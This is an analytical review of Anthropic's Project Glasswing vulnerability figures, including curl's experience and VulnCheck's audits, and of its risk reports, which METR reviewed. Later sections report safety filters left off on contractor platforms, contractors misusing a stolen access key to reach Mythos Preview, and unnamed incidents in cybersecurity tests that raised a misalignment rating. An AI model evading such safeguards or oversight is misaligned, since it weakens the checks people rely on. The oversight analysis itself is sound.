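Permission to publish also doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never reach Anthropic's ledger. Outside audits, such as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), therefore concentrate on open-source software, although the partners account for nearly all of the verified flaws Anthropic reported in October.

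Anthropic could require partners, as a condition of access, to report each quarter how many flaws they had confirmed, how many they had fixed and how long the fixes took. It would then publish the totals. Partners in sensitive industries would lose little, since nobody could trace a total across 200 organisations back to them. A few might refuse to join on those terms, but the model was scarce and the credits were generous, so Anthropic was in a strong position to ask.

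### OpenAI's and Google's programs

Anthropic's rivals also restrict some of their security tools, and they have promised to publish less about them. In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and suggests repairs, and opened it to selected partners as a private beta. The company wanted to use the beta to make the tool more accurate, but set no deadline for a public report. Its announcement gave some early results, including ten flaws in open-source software that had received entries in the public CVE catalogue. These results predated the beta, so they could not show what its users would find.

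The closest parallel to Anthropic's promise is OpenAI's promise, under Trusted Access for Cyber, to publish a technical deep-dive on GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI gave no date, and whether the document has appeared is unconfirmed. Naming a deadline exposed Anthropic to criticism, but it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI has the better record.

Google has kept Big Sleep, its agent for finding unknown software flaws, mostly for its own researchers. It announced the agent's first real-world find, in the database software SQLite, in November 2024, and has since kept a public list of flaws that Big Sleep discovered. A running list is in some ways better than a promised report, because readers don't have to wait for a deadline. But Google chooses what to include, and the list doesn't show how many false alarms the researchers had to discard.

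Google came closer to a conventional promise with CodeMender, an agent that writes repairs. When it announced the tool in October 2025, it said it intended to publish technical papers and reports in the coming months. Whether it has done so is unconfirmed. Google also reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. This is far fewer than 129,000, but the figure counts repairs, in code that anyone can read.

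## What Project Glasswing's published figures show

Anthropic publishes far more about its own scanning of open-source software than about its partners' work. In May 2026 it opened a public dashboard with a total for each stage, from a model first flagging a possible flaw to the repair, alongside the disclosure ledger of individual findings. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 findings and 629 repairs. Supporters can correctly calculate from the dashboard that Claude is right 94% of the time, though the same data also show that the program has repaired less than 2% of what it found, which critics can cite.

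### What each number counts

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate finding as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model reports, before anyone has checked it. The total number of candidates includes findings from several Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, and the dashboard's date range begins in November 2025, five months before Glasswing.

Anthropic passes some candidate flaws to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers. The true-positive rate is the share of these candidates that the firms judge to be real.

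| Count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 217 |

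The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's (2026) first dashboard, except the last, which VulnCheck counted in the ledger. The reports had gone to 281 projects by May and 680 by November.

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports Anthropic sent to maintainers had been through a firm's review. It has therefore reported about 31% of its 6,009 valid findings, not the 85% obtained by treating all the reports as a subset of those findings. The other 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds, went to maintainers with no outside check. In May Anthropic said it sent unreviewed reports when maintainers asked for them. The November wording is looser and seems to allow for unreviewed reports that nobody requested.

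"Patched" means that maintainers released a fix after Anthropic sent its report. Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it.

### Choosing a denominator

The 629 patches are 1.7% of all candidates and 12.4% of the flaws Anthropic reported. The ledger's 217 fixes are 0.6% of the candidates and 4.3% of the reported flaws. The highest of these four percentages is about twenty times the lowest. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also gave both percentages for May, when 97 patches made up about 6% of the reported flaws and less than 1% of the candidates.

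Dividing the number of repaired flaws by all candidates is unfair to maintainers, who can't repair a flaw nobody has told them about. It also counts candidates that are duplicates or not real flaws. Dividing by the number of reports better measures what happens once a maintainer knows about a flaw, though it still mixes old reports with ones sent a few days before the count.

One way around this is to look only at the early reports. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, all of them more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, they would cover only 39% of them, so at least about 60% had no patch that Anthropic knew of. The true share without a patch could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later removed some reports as duplicates and misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

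Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6.1% to 12.4%, while the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were repairing more flaws, but Anthropic was sending reports much faster than they could deal with them.

In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, it had not noticed some fixes, and it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason was sound in May but cannot explain why some early reports still had no patch in November. The other two remain plausible. Anthropic also said that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers patched, which would make the typical wait look much shorter than it is.

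Anthropic describes human review as the main bottleneck. It wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. But a second queue forms after review. By November the firms had confirmed 4,147 findings that Anthropic had not reported through them, up from 1,259 in May. Maintainers already knew about some of these, and others were not worth reporting, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest. It also considers how many reports a project already has. Hiring more reviewers would therefore lengthen the second queue unless maintainers got more help too.

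### What "94% valid" means

Cornelißen points out that the true-positive rate covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic gives priority to the candidates that look most serious, so the reviewed ones were not a random sample. By May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, out of about 1,900 findings that the firms had reviewed in total. Roughly nine in ten reviewed findings therefore came from the top two severity levels, compared with 27% of all candidates at that time.

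Anthropic estimated from the May results that it had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It multiplied the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical by 62.4%, the share of assessed candidates that people had confirmed were real and of high or critical severity. The estimate is reasonable if the high and critical candidates still awaiting assessment resemble those already assessed. The dashboard gives much less basis for judging the candidates that the model considered minor.

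"Valid" also covers real flaws that someone else had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. Anthropic reasonably includes these because it has to rely on the firms' judgement at that stage and learns what the maintainers think only after they get the report. The 94.2% figure therefore measures how often the model described a real defect. Maintainers need to know whether the defect is a security problem, and curl's experience on that question was very different.

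### curl and the OSS Scanner

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, installed on billions of devices. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos Preview scan that someone with access to the model had run. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the curl security team spent several hours on them and was left with one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also turned up about twenty other bugs, with barely any false alarms among them.

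Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", because earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had the advantage of running first, when there were more easy bugs to find. curl is one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so the results of scanning it are weak evidence of what the model would find in neglected software.

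A larger test followed in the autumn. On 8 October Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It sends the maintainers the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. curl joined, and on 5 November it received an email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one medium and the rest low.

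According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers accepted five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not even bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

The model correctly reported a defect in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. It was right about a vulnerability in five (11%), which is the figure a security team would care about. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received from all sources earlier in the year.

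The 11% looks worse than it might elsewhere because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and nearly all of these reports were in that category. Anthropic's test of an early version of the scanner covered only findings rated high or critical. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 of these across 48 projects. They found 85 that met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 that were real but repeated known issues or other findings, and one that was invalid. The scanner may be much better at identifying serious flaws than at distinguishing minor bugs that affect security from those that don't.

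Other maintainers have been more enthusiastic. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly valued reports that included a working attack, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

A small team at curl had to handle the reports. Stenberg turned them into public issues over several days to spread out the work, and complained that the reports were far too long. Some came with patches that were almost right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings continue to be so trivial.

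### Disputed severity

Maintainers at other projects also rate many of the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In September, Garrity examined the findings in the ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

Anthropic's dashboard compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings and shows exact agreement on 88%. However, the comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, with priority given to those the firms confirm as serious. A finding that a firm downgraded is therefore less likely to be included.

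This filter probably has a large effect. In May, the firms agreed that 1,094 (69%) of the 1,587 valid findings Claude had rated high or critical were high or critical. In the November comparison, they agreed on 1,373 of 1,430 (96%). Claude's ratings may have improved, but nobody can tell by how much from a comparison that leaves out many of the disagreements. Even in the November comparison, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings and lowered most of the others to "high".

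Anthropic explains that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't access during a scan, so a flaw that one project rates critical may be minor to another. That surely explains part of the gap. Garrity objects that the ledger omits the scores behind each rating, such as the one for how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. If Anthropic published them, outsiders could see where Claude's ratings differ from the maintainers'.

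### VulnCheck's audits

For Garrity's first audit of the program, in April, VulnCheck searched the entire CVE catalogue for "Anthropic" and found 75 entries. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them, and 40 credited its researchers or their collaborators. Garrity could tie only one entry explicitly to Glasswing, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Garrity expected the report due in July to be "the real tell".

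A search like this misses flaws because CVE entries have no standard way to credit the finder. Garrity later added Anthropic's ledger, Linux kernel changes and security advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, and checked advisories by hand. By 9 November the total was 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. VulnCheck knew of attacks using two of them, including a flaw in the publishing software Ghost.

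These numbers only weakly support Garrity's argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The program is meant to get flaws repaired before attackers can use them, so a low number of attacks could also mean that it is working. The 0.5% is one company's finds as a share of everything that anyone reported in any software. Garrity's list of 442 also includes Firefox flaws published in February and March, before the program began, so it is not a count of Glasswing's results.

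The audits are more useful on Anthropic's record-keeping. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and that the FreeBSD flaw was missing from the ledger. The dashboard now includes that flaw. Garrity also estimated that sending all the candidates to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the pace up to then. Since then, the number of unreported candidates has grown from 21,423 to 32,879, though many may not be worth reporting.

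In September Garrity found inconsistent figures on Anthropic's pages. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger marked 202 as fixed, and two other lists contained 70 and 82 CVEs. Anthropic was adding entries infrequently and in large batches, so the date it gave for revealing a finding could be earlier than the day the public first saw it. It has since updated the dashboard more regularly, with versions dated 2 October and 2 November.

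Garrity's harshest claim is that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes between September and November. The 15 is the increase in ledger entries marked "fixed". On the dashboard, the number of patched flaws rose by 208 in the same period, from 421 to 629. Cornelißen also objects to VulnCheck's use of the lower total.

Anthropic has not clearly explained why the two counts differ so much. A delay may explain part of the gap, since its policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, and the ledger may not show a flaw as fixed until then. But the 421 patches Anthropic had counted by early September were all more than 45 days old by 2 November, when the ledger still marked only 217 findings as fixed. Garrity is right that the figures don't reconcile, though the larger one is probably more accurate.

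Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. It marks a finding as withdrawn when it repeats an issue already known to others, and only 419 entries have that label, some of them for different reasons. Garrity instead interprets the rise in duplicates as a result of delay, reasoning that the longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. That does happen, but the duplicate label doesn't cover it. In September, Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

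Anthropic says on the dashboard's information page that three totals fell because it stopped counting many findings it had discovered were duplicates. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic put the number of unreviewed reports at just under 5,000 in October, while the November dashboard lists 3,225. That drop is about as large as the rise in duplicates. If most of the duplicates were among the unreviewed reports, roughly a third of the unreviewed reports in October described flaws that Anthropic had already reported to the maintainers. An outside review would probably have caught many of these duplicates.

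VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Garrity's posts end with an invitation to try its products. As Cornelißen notes, this commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, though it may explain the sharp headlines. Most of the counts match Anthropic's pages, and Garrity repeatedly acknowledges that AI tools are valuable for finding flaws.

### Withheld detail and the new deadlines

When Schneier complained in June about missing details and odd data, outsiders could check very little. Definitions have since explained some of the oddities, but others, such as the gap between patched and fixed flaws, remain unexplained. Schneier also said it was untrue that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. A commenter on the post fairly objected that nobody could be sure of that either without the missing data.

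The ledger now addresses part of the complaint. Once the disclosure period for a finding ends, Anthropic names the affected project and usually publishes its analysis of the flaw. Before then, the public sees little more than a hash, dates, a status and severity ratings, so readers can count the findings but can't judge whether they matter.

More detail should appear in 2027, when Anthropic starts publishing flaws sooner after reporting them. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw, and 45 days for any other, starting with flaws it reports on 1 January 2027. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, adds that Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, and will publish full technical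 details 30 days after a patch. It will negotiate longer periods for flaws that are hard to fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

The announcement also covers serious flaws that Anthropic had left unpublished past the old 90-day deadline, which confirms that it had not been applying the limit strictly. Maintainers got another 30 days to fix them, and on 1 January Anthropic will begin publishing those that remain unpatched. The leniency was defensible while maintainers were overwhelmed, but it kept the public from seeing which flaws were still unpatched.

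Anthropic says it shortened the periods because AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, a reason also reported in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). If attackers can find a flaw for themselves, keeping it secret protects users less. But many of the early reports had no known patch after five months, so many maintainers may miss the new deadline, and Anthropic would then be describing unpatched flaws to attackers who had not found them. The 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic's report show that independent discovery happens, but they are too few to show how often.

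The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. Pogorelec reported that the OSS Scanner's unreviewed findings were also exempt from the old 90-day limit. If Anthropic treats its earlier unreviewed reports the same way, most of the 5,087 have no fixed date for publication. The curl project, though, posts its reports publicly with the maintainers' verdicts, so anyone can check each of Claude's claims there.

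### The partners' own software

None of these figures covers what the partners found in their own products. For the 129,000 flaws in the October survey, there is no public list, no review by the six firms and no count of duplicates.

The open-source results are a poor guide to the partners' missing results. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign paid staff to fix it, while an open-source fix often depends on volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Claude Security, a separate tool based on a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by then. So the partners may have fixed far more than 12% of what they found. But if they were as quick to call a bug a vulnerability as Claude was with curl, many of the 129,000 are ordinary bugs.

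## Anthropic's periodic risk reports and their outside reviews

Anthropic promised a single report on one program, Glasswing. It has also promised regular reports on the risks of all its models, including some that only its own staff use. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which sets the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, introduced these regular reports when it took effect on 24 February.

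The company had already published two similar documents, a pilot risk report in 2025 and a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. With the second, it kept a promise made at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to publish a sabotage report for every future model that was clearly more capable (Anthropic, 2026).

### What the policy requires

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, states, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must give the evidence on what the models can do, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose notable cases in which the company departed from the practices described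 in the previous report. These rules are firmer than the safety goals Anthropic sets itself under the same policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company expressly says those goals are not hard commitments.

A lab can develop a much more capable model in less than six months, so two further rules require an analysis between reports. The first applies when Anthropic decides to "publicly deploy a model" that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The second covers models that only its staff use. Anthropic must publish an analysis "within 30 days of determining" that such a model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed. These risks are misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model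 meets the threshold under both rules, and the second rule sets no deadline for that decision.

Outside review is required only when a report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Any of four parties can decide that a report is significantly redacted: Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the employee responsible for the policy, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report.

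Reviewers get a nearly unredacted copy of the report and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions are reasonable, and can restrict what they publish only to protect confidential information. These terms are good, but a company that wrongly believes its model is below the threshold for outside review doesn't have to commission the review that might correct the mistake. At least 200 employees see the full report, though, and any of them could object.

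Anthropic has missed one of its own deadlines before, finishing a round of safety tests three days after a three-month limit. It disclosed the delay in October 2024 and lengthened the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. The disclosure is to its credit, since few outsiders could have noticed the delay, but the change also shows that Anthropic can relax the deadlines it sets for itself.

### Was the discussion of Mythos Preview late?

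Within weeks of the new policy taking effect, Anthropic faced a dispute over whether it had followed the rules on new models. On 7 April, the day it announced Project Glasswing, it published a system card for Mythos Preview and a separate update on the model's alignment risks. A LessWrong contributor argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* that both documents probably came too late.

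When Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, Version 3.0 required it to "publish a discussion" of how that model changed the latest risk report. Several Glasswing launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April. If their access counted as public deployment, Anthropic published the discussion weeks late.

The policy did not define public deployment, but Anthropic seems to have treated the April release, to about 50 organisations, as public. The contributor's best evidence is the system card, in which Anthropic quoted this rule and then said that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. The contributor saw no principled reason to count access for 40 additional organisations as public but not the earlier access for launch partners such as Apple and Microsoft.

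It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has answered this argument. One commenter on the post set out its likely reply, which is that a deployment is public only if the general public can use the model. On this reading Anthropic owed no discussion, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier card or from a time when the company planned a general release. Other commenters were unpersuaded. One complained that Anthropic habitually implies a commitment, then adopts a narrower reading when people hold it to the broader one.

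The likely reply fits the ordinary meaning of "public" better, since few people would use the word for a trial by a dozen invited companies. But it would mean that the policy had rules for models used only by staff and for models on general sale, and none for a model given to companies that run much of the world's software. It would also mean that Anthropic's system card cited a rule that didn't apply.

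The contributor's second argument, about the 30-day rule, is weaker. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its discussion 42 days later. Under version 3.0, the 30 days began when Anthropic determined that an internal model "could pose significant risks" beyond those of its public models. Anthropic therefore missed the deadline only if it made that determination by about 8 March, rather than later or not at all.

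Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk of Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company could argue that a very low risk is not a significant one. A critic could answer that the rule concerned the increase in risk, not its absolute size. The contributor asked Claude Opus 4.6, which favoured the critic's reading but found the wording too ambiguous to establish a violation, and that seems right.

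In the update, Anthropic also admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally. This admission helps the company under a literal reading of the rule, because it can't have determined that a risk existed before it noticed the risk. The admission is also a good argument for the contributor's proposal that Anthropic should have to make the determination before deploying a model internally.

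Anthropic has since clarified part of the wording. Under version 3.4, the test is whether the new model's risks "significantly exceed" those already analysed. But the 30 days still start with Anthropic's own determination, and the reporting rules still use "publicly deploy" without defining it.

### The February report

Anthropic published its first risk report under the policy in February 2026. The report is just over 100 pages long, and the company redacted one appendix entirely, including its title, in the public version.

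METR reviewed the section in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In its review of 8 May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models inside the company, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

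METR's objection to the main argument was more serious. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but METR objected that AI might speed up research dangerously while people still did some of the work. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model.

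Anthropic planned to change the public report in response. METR published two versions of its review, one of the original text and one of the expected revision, and recommended the first to readers. This was a good way to handle a correction, because a review of the revised text alone would have hidden the faults METR had found.

### The August report

The second report came out on 14 August, ten days short of six months after the policy took effect. Its coverage date was 15 July, so Anthropic used all 30 days the policy allows. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report is 186 pages long.

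Its most serious disclosure concerned filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, but many vendors had no screening that would have stopped a would-be weapon-maker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have drawn attention to the problem.

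Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the users had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other work. Employees read all 62 transcripts from other work and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

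The conclusion is plausible, but the check was too limited for the red-teaming transcripts, where it mattered most. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 can't rule out that as many as one in ten of the 378 transcripts were concerning, and Anthropic could easily have read them all. Even then, a reader might not have recognised a concerning one, because a malicious red-teamer's questions would look like everybody else's.

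The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, in which it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery of the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

The disclosure came about four months after the filters began running on the platforms, and up to fifteen months after the problem began. Waiting was consistent with Anthropic's policy of reporting such departures "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". But the problem had made a published safety rating wrong. Anthropic was already planning other changes to the February report in the spring, and could have added a dated correction then.

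Anthropic disclosed another incident involving contractors. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was giving only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The contractors had access to a version without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and no one took model weights or customer data.

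The August report also raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", for a different reason. Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but wanted the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Other findings in the two reports are harder to compare because Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds in between. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic found that its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The same finding might have put them over the old one.

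Before publication, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's 24-minute review described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful, but "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not restore the incident.

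A model that Anthropic trained is hardly an independent reviewer, and its review opens by disclosing the conflict of interest. But outsiders did learn from the review that an important incident was missing. The policy requires Anthropic to mark each redaction and try to give a brief reason, but readers could not have judged from a mark alone how important this redaction was.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was grateful that the company disclosed alarming information it did not have to. He assumed that it was not silently leaving out the worst of it, which only someone with inside access can check.

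### METR's reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the misalignment section first. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight because the reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and the reviewers wrote that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They could judge only whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, and could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

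Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team much closer, "employee-like" access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information on the public's behalf.

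On 5 November, METR published two documents based on closer access. One reviews the August report's section on automated research and focuses on a threshold in the policy. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic gives the example of a field that improves ninefold a year because computing power and efficiency each increase threefold. At double the rate, it would improve 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

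In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

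In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The August report understated the acceleration if they had, though its public wording was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate was right. Either way, omitting the doubt is hard to defend, because the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic could have written "about two" without telling its rivals anything about how it does research.

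The difference mattered because crossing the threshold makes a model "highly capable", which is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review. Anthropic placed itself just under the threshold, so outside review of the August report remained voluntary. It brought in METR anyway, so it probably was not trying to avoid scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested its own review, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not.

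### How fast Anthropic is accelerating

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the change is due to AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

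METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes further progress hard to measure.

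METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

The result depends partly on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. An outside evaluator with access to internal scores can therefore provide evidence that testing released models can't.

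Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public version and went further than the review of the August report had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. That same week, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

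The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, should therefore be the first to cover "highly capable" models. If Anthropic redacts it significantly, the policy will require a full outside review.

### What METR saw and could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment without METR's consent. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

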